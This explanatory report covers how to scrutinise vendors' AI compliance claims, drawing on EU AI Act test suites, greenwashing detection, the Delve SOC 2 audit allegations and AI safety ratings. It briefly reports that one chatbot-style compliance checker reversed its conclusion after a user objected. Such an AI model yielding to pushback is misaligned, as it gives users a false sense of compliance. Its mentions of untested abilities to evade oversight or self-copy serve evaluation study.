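If a standard offers certification, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, the checker should ask for the certificate and read its scope, which may cover only one office or business unit. "Compliant with ISO/IEC 42001", without the word "certified", often means the company reached this conclusion itself.

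Voluntary guidance such as the NIST framework has no pass mark, so a company that calls itself "compliant" with it is claiming only to have used it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models as voluntary guidance that companies can use to demonstrate compliance with the binding AI Act. A company that signs the Code promises to follow it, but the checker still needs evidence that it does.

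### Tests that claim to measure legal compliance

A vendor may offer a benchmark score as proof that it complies with a law. Guldimann and colleagues published scores from COMPL-AI, an early and careful attempt to turn the EU AI Act into tests, but much of the legal text was lost in the conversion. They started from six principles in the Act, derived technical requirements from them, and then looked for benchmarks that fitted each requirement.

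They found no technical requirement for the model in the principle of human oversight, because oversight depends on people and on the system around the model. They found no adequate tool for explainability, which is how well someone can account for an output. They also could not test corrigibility, which in the Act concerns how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome.

Several of the remaining tests were not very informative. All 12 models got a perfect mark for protecting personal data, because the test couldn't detect memorised data in any of them. Those marks still raise every model's average. The copyright test looked only for passages from popular books. Guldimann and colleagues tested interpretability, meaning whether users can make sense of an output, by measuring how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

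Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about training. GPT-4 Turbo could score 0.84 and still not comply because benchmarks measure how a model behaves, while many of the Act's duties require companies to keep records, write documentation and register systems. They also warn that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding.

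Free online compliance checkers have the opposite gap. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them, including COMPL-AI. Ten deal with prohibited practices and with whether a system is high-risk. Only four or five deal with each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. The European Commission's own checker deals with none of these seven articles. That is reasonable for a tool that only sorts systems into risk classes, but a user who finishes the questionnaire may think it covered the whole law.

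Tao and colleagues found that two checkers give a compliance score without always making its basis clear. Such a score can come from the user's own answers or from matching documents against a list. None of the 12 checkers visibly tested whether a user's answers made sense, and one chatbot-style checker changed its conclusion after the user objected. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may foster "a false sense of compliance".

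Researchers can also disagree about what a test covers. Tao and colleagues count COMPL-AI as covering Article 14, on human oversight. Guldimann and colleagues have no specific test for oversight and cite Article 14 only to support their interpretability measure. Both descriptions are defensible, and a vendor could quote the more generous one.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code of Practice lists. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned making things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Most of the six benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, so tests for these abilities may exist elsewhere. But the result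 shows that a developer can't satisfy the Code with the familiar scores in its product announcements.

Emmerson and colleagues have since filled part of the gap by sorting their 19 benchmarks under the four main risks in the Code, one of which is loss of control. They state that their index is not a complete measure of legal compliance, but readers may miss this. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

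Paul and Nandy wrote 43 pass-or-fail checks for Articles 9 to 15 and some related duties, which run automatically whenever a company updates its system. On two business systems, the checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit with about 75% less labour. The main difficulty is that Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness without giving a number, so each company has to choose its own thresholds. Two vendors with very different products could both pass all 43 checks. Paul and Nandy therefore record every threshold and the reason for it, which allows an outsider to object. Some of their checks also require only a low level of evidence. One confirms that a summary of the model's training data exists and is machine-readable, but not that it is accurate.

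### Questions to send, and evasive answers

A checker can put all of this to a vendor in one short letter.

| Question | Evasive answer |
|---|---|
| Which edition of which framework did you use, and how many requirements does it contain? | "We align with leading frameworks." |
| Which requirements did you exclude, and who is responsible for each? | "We cover everything applicable." |
| How many requirements are mapped, have a control in place, have records of operation, and have passed a test? | "Every category maps to our controls." |
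| Who ran the tests, and what result would have counted as a failure? | "We test continuously." |
| Which version and settings did you assess, and are they the defaults? | "The whole platform is covered." |
| When did you last test, and what have you changed since? | "We review coverage regularly." |
| How many separate controls are behind the figure, and how do the most serious requirements score? | "Our approach is defence in depth." |

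A good answer contains counts, names and dates. An evasive one gives an adjective instead of a number, or a credible but irrelevant document, such as a SOC 2 report in reply to a question about how the model behaves. Vendors sometimes decline to answer on security grounds. That can be fair for the details of a control, but an attacker learns almost nothing from the fact that 60 of 120 requirements have one. "We don't track that" is also useful, since it suggests that the vendor counted mappings. Even a full answer is only the vendor's own account until someone tests a sample of it.

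### The vendor's reply

Mapping is useful because it shows a buyer which feature is supposed to deal with which risk and which requirements no feature addresses. It is also the easiest way to start, since nobody can test a control before deciding what it is for. The mapping becomes misleading only when the vendor reports it as coverage. For some requirements, a document is enough. The Act, for example, obliges providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation, so the checker needs only to read it and compare it with the list of required contents.

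Many exclusions are legitimate. Paul and Nandy point out that a company that builds a product on another developer's model doesn't normally owe documentation of that model's training data. The model's developer owes a summary of that data, and the company documents only what it controls, such as its own fine-tuning data. Counting the missing documentation against the company would be too strict. A checker should accept an exclusion if the vendor can say who has the duty instead, and why.

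Accepting the exclusions changes the result only slightly in this example. The vendor has tested and passed 36 of 120 requirements (30%) if none of the 20 exclusions are legitimate, 36 of 110 (33%) if half are, and 36 of 100 (36%) if all are. The choice of evidence level moves the result between 36% and 95%, so the checker should spend most of the effort on evidence. The buyer also has to keep its own count, because it now has to meet any requirement that the vendor properly assigns to the customer.

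Requiring tests on the current version can be too strict for a vendor that releases an update every two weeks. An older result is acceptable if the vendor can explain why the changes since then don't affect the control and say which changes would make it retest.

Some vendors already report that their coverage is incomplete. The makers of Aegis, another security tool for AI agents, rate its protection against goal hijacking as "Partial" and state that no single tool eliminates all risk. In *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 (2025-2026)*, Attestix contrasts its own "honest per-risk coverage" with the many frameworks that claim to cover all ten risks. Such candour is also a selling point, so Attestix should get the same letter as everyone else.

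## Reading the documents for warning signs

Vendors that avoid the questions above have usually still published many documents, such as audit reports, trust pages and system cards, which a checker can screen without their help. Some screening methods count what a company left out, and others examine the wording of what it included. Most of these methods come from research on greenwashing, and they flag documents that need a closer look.

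### Counting what a company left out

In 2016 the management researchers Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou published a measure of selective disclosure. It starts from the environmental indicators that apply to a company, such as water use and emissions of various gases. The researchers work out what share of the indicators the company discloses. Then they weight each indicator by the environmental damage behind it and work out the share again. A company that reports trivial items and leaves out serious ones does well on the plain count and badly on the weighted one:

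selective disclosure = share of indicators disclosed − share disclosed when weighted by damage

Suppose ten indicators apply and a company discloses eight, but the two it withholds account for 60% of the damage. Its plain share is 80%, its weighted share is 40%, and the gap is 40 points. If it disclosed only those two, the gap would be 20% − 60%, or −40 points, because it would be reporting few of the indicators but most of the damage.

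Marquis, Toffel and Zhou applied the measure to 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. That makes sense if campaigners and journalists watch the worst polluters most closely. If the same holds in AI, checkers should worry less about the few well-known developers and more about small vendors that get little attention.

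The measure is harder to apply to AI because AI risks have no agreed damage cost, so the checker has to choose the weights. In the example of the vendor with 120 requirements, 36 had passed a current test, and only two of those were among the 12 most serious. If the vendor publishes just those 36 results, the plain share is 30%. The weighted share is 6 points lower if the 12 serious requirements carry half the total weight, and 12 points lower if they carry nine-tenths. A checker should try several weightings and trust the flag only if it appears under all of them.

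Another common measure compares how much a company discloses with how well it performs. Scores for the two come on different scales, so researchers standardise each one. They subtract the average for comparable companies and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread:

gap = (disclosure − average disclosure) ÷ spread of disclosure − (performance − average performance) ÷ spread of performance

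Suppose a company scores 75 for disclosure, where the average is 60 and the spread is 10, and 40 for performance, where the average is 50 and the spread is 20. Its disclosure is 1.5 spreads above average and its performance is 0.5 below. The gap is 2, so the company talks much more than its performance would justify. Because the measure is relative, nobody stands out in an industry where everyone exaggerates equally. The performance score usually comes from an outside rater, and raters often disagree.

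Bose and Bouraoui (2026), in *The Price of Greenwashing*, tried to detect greenwashing without raters. They trained a model to predict American companies' greenhouse gas emissions, with error margins, from their size, profits and capital spending. They treat reported emissions well below the prediction as a sign of deception. Companies with larger shortfalls later had lower market value and profitability, which Bose and Bouraoui interpret as investors punishing greenwashers. But a company with unusually clean plants would also report less than the model predicts, so the method can flag the best performers as well as dishonest companies. It also has no obvious counterpart in AI, because nothing in a developer's accounts predicts how often its model will help an attacker.

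### Sorting sentences into actions, plans and neither

Most companies publish far more prose than numbers, and researchers have tried to get software to read it. They usually have people label some sentences, for example as specific or vague, train a language model on them, and count how often the model agrees with people on sentences it hasn't seen. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 61 such works. The easier tasks are close to solved. Models can tell almost perfectly whether a passage is about the climate, but simple keyword lists often do surprisingly well too, which suggests that the task needs little understanding.

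Telling a specific commitment from a vague one is still difficult, partly because people disagree about the answer. For example, a safety framework might say, "We aim to test all major releases before launch." "All" and "before launch" sound firm, but "aim" doesn't promise success and "major" is undefined. If two careful readers label the sentence differently, a model's accuracy on sentences like it doesn't mean much.

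The survey also found weak testing practices. Few studies report how uncertain their results are, and many leave out a baseline, the score that a trivial method would get. If 80% of the sentences in a test set are specific, a program that labels every sentence specific is 80% accurate. Many experiments use clean, balanced collections of sentences that don't resemble real reports.

According to Calamai and colleagues, no dataset of verified greenwashing cases exists. This is the most serious problem for a checker, because researchers can measure whether a model detects vague wording but not whether vague wording indicates a misleading company. Often it doesn't, since misleading claims can also be specific, as MORSECORP's security score of 104 was.

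In *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks*, Ong, Mao and colleagues (2025) link each claim to an action. They collected 2,004 statements from 1,679 sustainability reports by companies listed in Singapore. Five annotators marked the topics in each statement, such as cutting carbon emissions, and labelled the company's stated action on each topic as "implemented", "planning" or "indeterminate". "Indeterminate" meant that the wording left unclear whether or how the company intended to act. Of the 2,723 pairs of topic and action, 1,459 were implemented, 379 planned and 885, almost a third, indeterminate.

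Software did much worse than the annotators. Ong and colleagues scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the pairs and raises few false ones. The model that did best on new subjects scored about 47.5 on them, compared with 62 on the kinds of subject it had trained on. Most of the loss came from missing topics, including obvious ones such as "carbon emissions". General-purpose language models scored between 18 and 48 on new subjects, depending on the model and the test. Those models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. The score on new subjects is the relevant one for AI claims, because memory poisoning and jailbreaks would be new to any model trained on sustainability reports.

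Even perfect software would only sort what companies say. "Implemented" means the company writes as if it has acted, and Ong and colleagues state that their dataset isn't meant to identify greenwashing definitively. Still, someone with one vendor to check can apply the three labels by hand in an hour or so. Microsoft's entry "Govern, Map, Measure, Manage functions addressed" would be indeterminate, because it names four headings and no action. A control the vendor plans to release next quarter shouldn't count as covered. The "implemented" statements are the ones worth requesting evidence for.

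### The Delve reports

Comparing a document with others like it can reveal more than reading it closely. A recent example is the case of Delve, an American start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar credentials. In late December 2025 someone emailed hundreds of its clients saying that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public. An employee of one client then pooled notes with people at others. In March 2026 that employee, writing anonymously as DeepDelver (2026), published *Delve*, an analysis accusing the company of faking compliance.

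The same repetition can be harmless in one part of a SOC 2 report and alarming in another because different parties write them. The company being audited describes its system and lists its controls. The auditor must design the tests, record the results and write the opinion. Similar lists of controls are unsurprising when two clients use the same software.

The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and DeepDelver searched them for odd phrases. In 493 reports, the infrastructure was described as "cloud architecture including database, networking devices, virtual servers, etc." The ungrammatical phrase "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" appeared in 492. Both were in the part that describes the client, so they show that clients adopted a template without much care. An auditor could still have tested every control properly.

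The repetition in the auditor's part is harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2, which covers whether controls worked over a period. All 259 stated that the same four controls could not be tested because the events that would trigger them had not happened. According to these reports, no client had suffered a security incident, made significant changes to key staff or their roles, or lost a customer whose data it would then have had to delete. The fourth control concerned insurance against cyberattacks.

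Some simple arithmetic shows how unlikely this is. Suppose each client had a 95% chance of getting through the period without a significant staff change. If the clients were independent of one another, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 259 times:

0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017, or about 1.7 in a million

The result depends heavily on the 95% figure. If each client had a 99% chance of no change, the chance of no change across the whole set would be about 7%, and at 99.7% it would be about even. Many clients were start-ups and DeepDelver gives the period as three months, so 95% may be too low for some of them. For security incidents, 99.7% is believable, as DeepDelver partly concedes, particularly if small companies don't notice or report every breach. That figure is much less believable for staff changes, since start-ups often hire and lose people.

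An auditor can test the insurance control by asking to see the company's policy. All 259 reports instead gave the absence of cyber incidents as the reason for not testing it, which has nothing to do with whether a policy exists. Anyone who had thought about the control for even one client would probably have noticed the mistake.

DeepDelver found other traces of automatic drafting. Someone had typed "g" into most fields of one spreadsheet row, apparently as a test, and the matching report was full of "g"s. In early August 2025, the word "The" appeared at the start of a standard sentence about organisation charts, and every later report had it. One draft had one audit firm's cover and another firm's licence number. Descriptions of cloud hosting differed only in the provider's name.

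The analysis also found a fault that any buyer could catch by reading a single report. One client had written its own, more detailed description that said the audit covered five categories, including privacy and confidentiality, but the report listed tests for security only. Comparing the scope on the opening pages with the tests at the back takes a few minutes and works equally well on a system card.

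### What Delve replied, and where the case stands

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says it expects reports to overlap in structure and language because compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards. It also says that it provides only drafts for customers to edit, and that licensed outside auditors then test the controls and issue the final reports.

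The point about templates plausibly explains the odd sentences, but not the identical results. A template can supply the wording for "we could not test this control because nothing happened", but it doesn't explain why 259 companies had that same result. The point about auditors is stronger, because the leaked files were drafts and the auditors could have changed them later. DeepDelver compared some drafts with clients' published final reports and found that the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. Someone with a larger set of final reports could settle the matter by counting how many record a failed control or a changed conclusion.

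The source's author is an anonymous, dissatisfied customer who admits adopting policies known to be inaccurate and keeping quiet about it while selling to other companies. Delve says the author, or someone connected to them, took the data in a cyberattack. These are reasons to be careful with the account of sales calls and motives, and with the accusations against individuals. They matter less for the phrase counts, because anyone who has the files can repeat the search.

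Delve has since conceded some points. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, calls the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet" and says that the company "fell short" of its own standard as it grew. He also announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that interacts with audit workflows. Delve has offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and promised to label its templates more clearly as guidance. It accepts that it supplies templates and drafts, but denies faking evidence or signing reports. The claim that auditors approved reports without testing anything remains an allegation.

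Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. The AICPA, which sets the SOC 2 criteria and can act against auditors who are its members, posted a notice that it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor.

Delve is also a defendant in a proposed class action in Texas over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that the attackers got in through LiteLLM, widely used open-source software whose maker had obtained its security credentials through Delve. The amended complaint of April 2026 alleges at least 494 fabricated reports. The leak contained the same number of SOC 2 reports, so the complaint probably relies on DeepDelver's analysis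 and doesn't independently confirm it. No court had found any defendant liable by then, and there is no known charge or ruling against Delve since.

The accounting profession has adopted much the same screen for peer review, in which firms periodically check one another's work. A reviewer might once have looked at a single SOC 2 file, but one is often not enough, according to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). Where a reviewer sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, the guidance suggests comparing several reports, often about five, from different partners at the firm. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the firm's work doesn't meet professional standards.

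Buyers can use the same method without leaked documents. A company with thirty suppliers may already hold five reports from the same audit firm, which its staff can compare. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests asking the compliance platform what the auditor can see and at what stage. It also recommends confirming that the auditor designed the tests and did not receive pre-written conclusions.

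### Reading system cards and safety frameworks

AI developers' own safety documents are easier to screen in one respect, because each one usually follows the structure of the one before. The checker can list every test and commitment in the old document and mark each one as unchanged, changed or gone in the new one. Repeated wording isn't suspicious here, since the same company wrote both documents, but a repeated result might be. If a figure for the new model matches the old model's to the last decimal place, the checker can ask whether anyone ran the test again.

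There is much less research on omissions in these documents than on sustainability reports, so nobody knows how often a missing result hides a bad one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one instructive case. The first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The April 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other policies. The company announced the change and gave a reason, which is good practice. But a 2026 statement that a model satisfies the framework covers a different set of risks from the same statement in 2023, and readers can't tell that from the statement alone.

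A developer can also publish the whole document late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a short document much like a system card, until April. In the weeks between, people were using a leading model with no public account of its safety tests.

Companies sometimes drop a test for good reasons. A test no longer distinguishes between models once they all get full marks, and publishing detailed biological results might help an attacker. Companies can easily explain such a reason, so the checker should look for that explanation and for a harder test that replaces the old one.

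Edits to a published document are easy to miss. OpenAI dated its September 2026 changes to the GPT-6 Astra card, so readers can see what the company added and when. Without such a log, a reader needs a copy saved on the day of release, which ordinary software can compare with the current page. Web archives don't hold every page, so it's a good habit to save any page that a purchase depends on. The version the buyer relied on may be gone by the time a dispute starts.

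Missing sample sizes are a common problem and the easiest to quantify. A refusal rate of 91.5%, like the one OpenAI reported for Astra, is more precise if it comes from 2,000 requests than from 200. With 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 95%. With 2,000, the range narrows to roughly 90% to 93%. Even if a tester tries 50 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 6%. These ranges assume that the requests resemble what real attackers would send, which no sample size can guarantee.

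A count of what a company reviewed, such as Anthropic's 141,006 runs, needs the total beside it. A result without a comparison can also mislead, even when correct. OpenAI helped readers compare by giving 59% for an earlier model alongside Astra's 91.5%. A developer that quoted only its own perfect COMPL-AI mark for protecting personal data would appear to have solved the problem, even though all 12 models got the same mark. The missing baselines in greenwashing research are the same fault.

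Omissions are hardest to catch when there is no sign in the text that something is missing. A reader of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report who didn't know about its contractor platforms had no reason to notice their absence. A checker can partly address this by listing every place where the company uses the model, drawing on job advertisements, product pages and news reports as well as the safety document, and then asking which of those places the safeguards cover. Such a list might have included the contractor platforms, though only Anthropic's records could show that the filters were off.

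Another warning sign, familiar from pollution testing, is a cluster of readings just below a legal limit. Most AI documents give too few individual measurements to check for this.

### Why a flag is not a finding

Suppose a screen catches 80% of inflated claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, which would be very good for a method that only reads documents. A checker runs it on 1,000 claims, of which 100 are inflated. It flags 80 of the inflated claims and 90 of the 900 honest ones, so 90 of the 170 flagged claims, or 53%, are honest.

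The reason is that honest claims outnumber inflated ones nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The share of inflated claims in the whole group, known as the base rate, therefore matters as much as the quality of the screen:

| Inflated claims in the whole group | Inflated among flagged claims | Inflated among unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
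| 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 40% | 84% | 13% |
| 57% | 91% | 23% |

The two highest rates come from checks of environmental claims cited by Calamai and colleagues. A 2022 Australian check of 247 businesses put the share making misleading claims at 57%, and an international one from 2020 found such claims on 40% of about 500 websites. Both were sweeps, a kind of screen, so the true rates could be lower. Nobody has measured the rate for AI claims, but if it is close to these, a flag is strong evidence that a claim is misleading, and the absence of one is poor reassurance.

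The 80% and the 10% are also assumptions. Measuring them would require a set of claims that a court, a regulator or a thorough investigation had already sorted into inflated and honest, and no such set exists, even for greenwashing. A vendor that advertises "95% accuracy" for its screening software has most likely measured how often the software agrees with human labellers. That figure is also a coverage claim, and the checker can ask the vendor the same questions about it.

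Two flags from unrelated screens are much stronger evidence than one. If the checker keeps only claims that fail two independent screens of this quality, 64 inflated and 9 honest claims remain from the original 1,000, so 88% of the flagged claims are inflated, but 36 inflated claims get through. Flags are often related, though. In the Delve leak, the repeated grammar, the repeated sentences and the batch of reports with an added "The" probably all come from a shared template, so together they are little more evidence than one of them alone. The insurance answer is further evidence, because a template explains how the mistake got into the drafts but not why an auditor would sign it.

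## Comparing independent ratings that disagree

Several groups now rate AI developers on safety, and their grades are free to look up. A checker who has flagged a document will often find that one of these groups has already graded the company behind it. But the raters disagree, and where they agree, it may only be because they read the same documents. Researchers have studied both problems for longer in ESG ratings, the scores that outside firms give companies for their environmental, social and governance conduct.

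### How far ESG raters disagree

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the 2014 ratings of 924 companies that were all scored by six prominent ESG raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. They calculated the correlation between each pair of raters' scores, which is 1 if the two sets rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. The 15 correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Of the three areas rated (environmental, social and governance), the raters agreed least on governance, where the correlations averaged 0.30.

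They also summed up the agreement of all six raters in a single figure, Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers generally want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The six raters' alpha was 0.55, so they disagreed 45% as much as they would have by chance. A company in Sustainalytics's top tenth could be rated below average by another.

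Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, correlate at about 0.99 between agencies. Berg and colleagues attribute the difference from ESG ratings partly to what is being rated. A default is a well-defined event and financial reporting standards have had a century to converge, whereas ESG performance has no agreed definition and in 2014 companies largely chose what to report. AI safety is much closer to ESG in both how well it is defined and how standardized its reporting is.

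### Scope, measurement and weight

Two raters can reach different scores because they cover different topics (scope), assess the same topic differently (measurement), or give the same topics different importance (weight). To separate these causes, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators behind the six ratings into 64 categories. The category "Water", for example, holds eleven indicators from all six raters, including water use, recycling and discharge. The researchers averaged each rater's indicators within a category and estimated how much weight the rater gave each category. Together, the averages and weights explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the published ratings, depending on the rater.

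Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The raters disagreed mainly about what companies were like, rather than about which issues mattered, so readers could not fix most of the problem by choosing the rater whose priorities they share. Whether one person is both chief executive and chair of the board is a matter of public record, yet the raters' scores on it correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tended to reach opposite conclusions.

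The 56% attributed to measurement includes cases where raters use different indicators for the same category. For example, one rater may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. The figure therefore doesn't mean that raters misread the same fact more than half the time. The split also depends on the categories. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, no two raters would have had anything in common and scope would have explained all of the disagreement. With a different statistical method, scope was as important as measurement. Weight contributed little throughout.

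In an invented example, two raters, A and B, score the same AI company out of 100. Both assess jailbreaks and protection against model theft, but only A assesses governance and only B assesses incident reporting.

| Category | A's weight | A's score | B's weight | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 50% | 80 | 30% | 50 |
| Protection against theft | 30% | 60 | 50% | 50 |
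| Governance | 20% | 90 | – | – |
| Incident reporting | – | – | 20% | 40 |
| Overall score | | 76 | | 48 |

The gap is 28 points, and the checker can split it in three steps:

- **Scope.** Governance adds 20% of 90, or 18 points, to A's total. Incident reporting adds 20% of 40, or 8 points, to B's. The difference is 10 points.
- **Measurement.** For the two shared categories, the checker gives both raters the same weights, here the average of the two, which is 40% each. The 30-point difference on jailbreaks then contributes 12 points and the 10-point difference on theft contributes 4, making 16.
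- **Weight.** The remaining 2 points come from the raters' different priorities.

The numbers are chosen to give shares (36%, 57% and 7%) close to the real ones. Berg and colleagues used the same logic, but they first put all ratings on a common scale, and they estimated the shared weights from the data.

The part of the gap that comes from scope reflects a choice, so a buyer who cares about incident reporting can reasonably follow Rater B. The measurement difference is a factual dispute, and jailbreaks alone account for nearly half of the whole gap, so the checker should ask both raters what they looked at. If Rater A copied the vendor's refusal rate and Rater B ran its own attacks on the model, B's score of 50 is the better evidence.

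### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that a rater who scored a company well in one category was more likely to score it well in the others, even after controlling for the company and the category. This rater effect, often called a halo effect, explained about 15% of the variation in category scores.

They did not establish the cause but suggested some possibilities. Many rating firms may assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so one person's general impression of a company affects all of its scores. S&P Global told them that some raters won't give a company a good score on an indicator if it leaves the matching question on a form unanswered, even if it performs well. A company that skips the whole form would then score badly on every indicator the form covers.

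Good marks in six categories from one rater are therefore weaker evidence than good marks from six raters who each looked at one category. The effect also limits the benefit of averaging raters, because their errors follow a pattern.

### Ratings that reward claims

A rater who marks down unanswered questions is partly rating how willing a company is to answer. That is defensible if companies that don't answer usually have something to hide, as the unravelling argument implies, but it also lets a company raise its score by writing more.

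The finance researchers Dennis Bams and Bram van der Kroft compared ESG ratings with companies' later performance and reported in 2022 that high ratings largely reflected promises of improvement that companies then failed to keep. If they are right, investors who favour highly rated companies make it cheaper for companies that break their promises to raise money.

The choice of rater can also change which companies look like greenwashers. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) applied the gap between disclosure and performance described earlier to 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities. They measured performance as greenhouse gas emissions per unit of revenue. They measured disclosure first with grades from CDP, a nonprofit that scores companies' answers to a climate questionnaire, and then with environmental scores from the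 data company LSEG, which now owns Refinitiv's ratings.

The two versions of the gap, one using CDP grades and the other LSEG scores, correlated at only 0.54. Both contain the same emissions figures, so the two disclosure scores must agree even less. With CDP grades, membership of a leading share index such as the FTSE 100 was the strongest predictor of a wide gap and was associated with a gap 0.78 units wider. With LSEG scores for the same companies, the difference was only 0.02. So the choice of rating determined whether companies in leading indexes appeared to greenwash more.

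The one result that held under both raters was that companies using more renewable energy had narrower gaps. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki read this as a sign that expensive, physically verifiable actions are harder to fake than index membership or pledges. The study covers one year and can't show cause and effect. They also chose their model from 421 candidates by how well it fitted the CDP version, so it was likely to fit the LSEG version less well. That could explain some weakening, but is unlikely to explain why the strongest effect disappeared.

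### Who rates AI companies, and how

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It relies on donations, including $10 million in 2015 from Elon Musk, whose company xAI has now received an F. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents and partly from a survey of the companies. Seven outside volunteer experts then graded each company in the areas they knew. The index covers 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores.

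No company scored above C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. Mistral objected that the framework does not suit its approach, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely any one model performs in use.

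The index shows some signs of rewarding disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is itself an indicator and gives the reviewers more to credit, though companies that are more open may also be more careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their highest grades for information sharing. Based on the published letter grades, leaving that area out would lower all three averages but not change their order. Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so the indicator partly measures agreement with the rater.

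SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rated only companies' safety frameworks, leaving out system cards and research papers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed it. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is meant to be aspirational.

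These scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues state that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, and that they take each framework at face value. They calculate that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best provision any competitor has published on each criterion. A company at the median could therefore, in principle, nearly triple its score by changing only the document.

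SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses this in a footnote. G42's rank could mean that SaferAI gave good advice, but a framework drafted with help from the people who later grade it can be expected to suit their criteria.

The 12 scored companies are the signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments that had published such a framework, as all signatories had promised to do. Six other signatories, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), had not published one by then, so they have no score. A reader who saw only the ranking would think that Cohere, with 8%, was the worst of the signatories.

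Other groups rate openness or promises rather than safety as a whole. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, counts how many of 100 facts about a model and its development a company discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in December 2025, when 13 companies were rated. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI tied for last with 14. The index isn't meant to measure safety, although a company's sales team might use a high score to imply that it does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that leading developers are disclosing less.

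In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. The weakest result was for protecting models against theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Companies have some reason not to describe their security in public, so a zero there can mean that a company protects its models poorly or that it chose not to disclose its measures.

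### The rankings side by side

Five companies appear in enough of these ratings to compare. The table adds AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that scored seven companies, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), using the edition closest in date to the SaferAI study. The number in brackets is each company's rank among the five.

| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
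|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% (1) | 34% (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| OpenAI | 17% (3) | 33% (2) | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 21% (2) | 20% (4) | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) |
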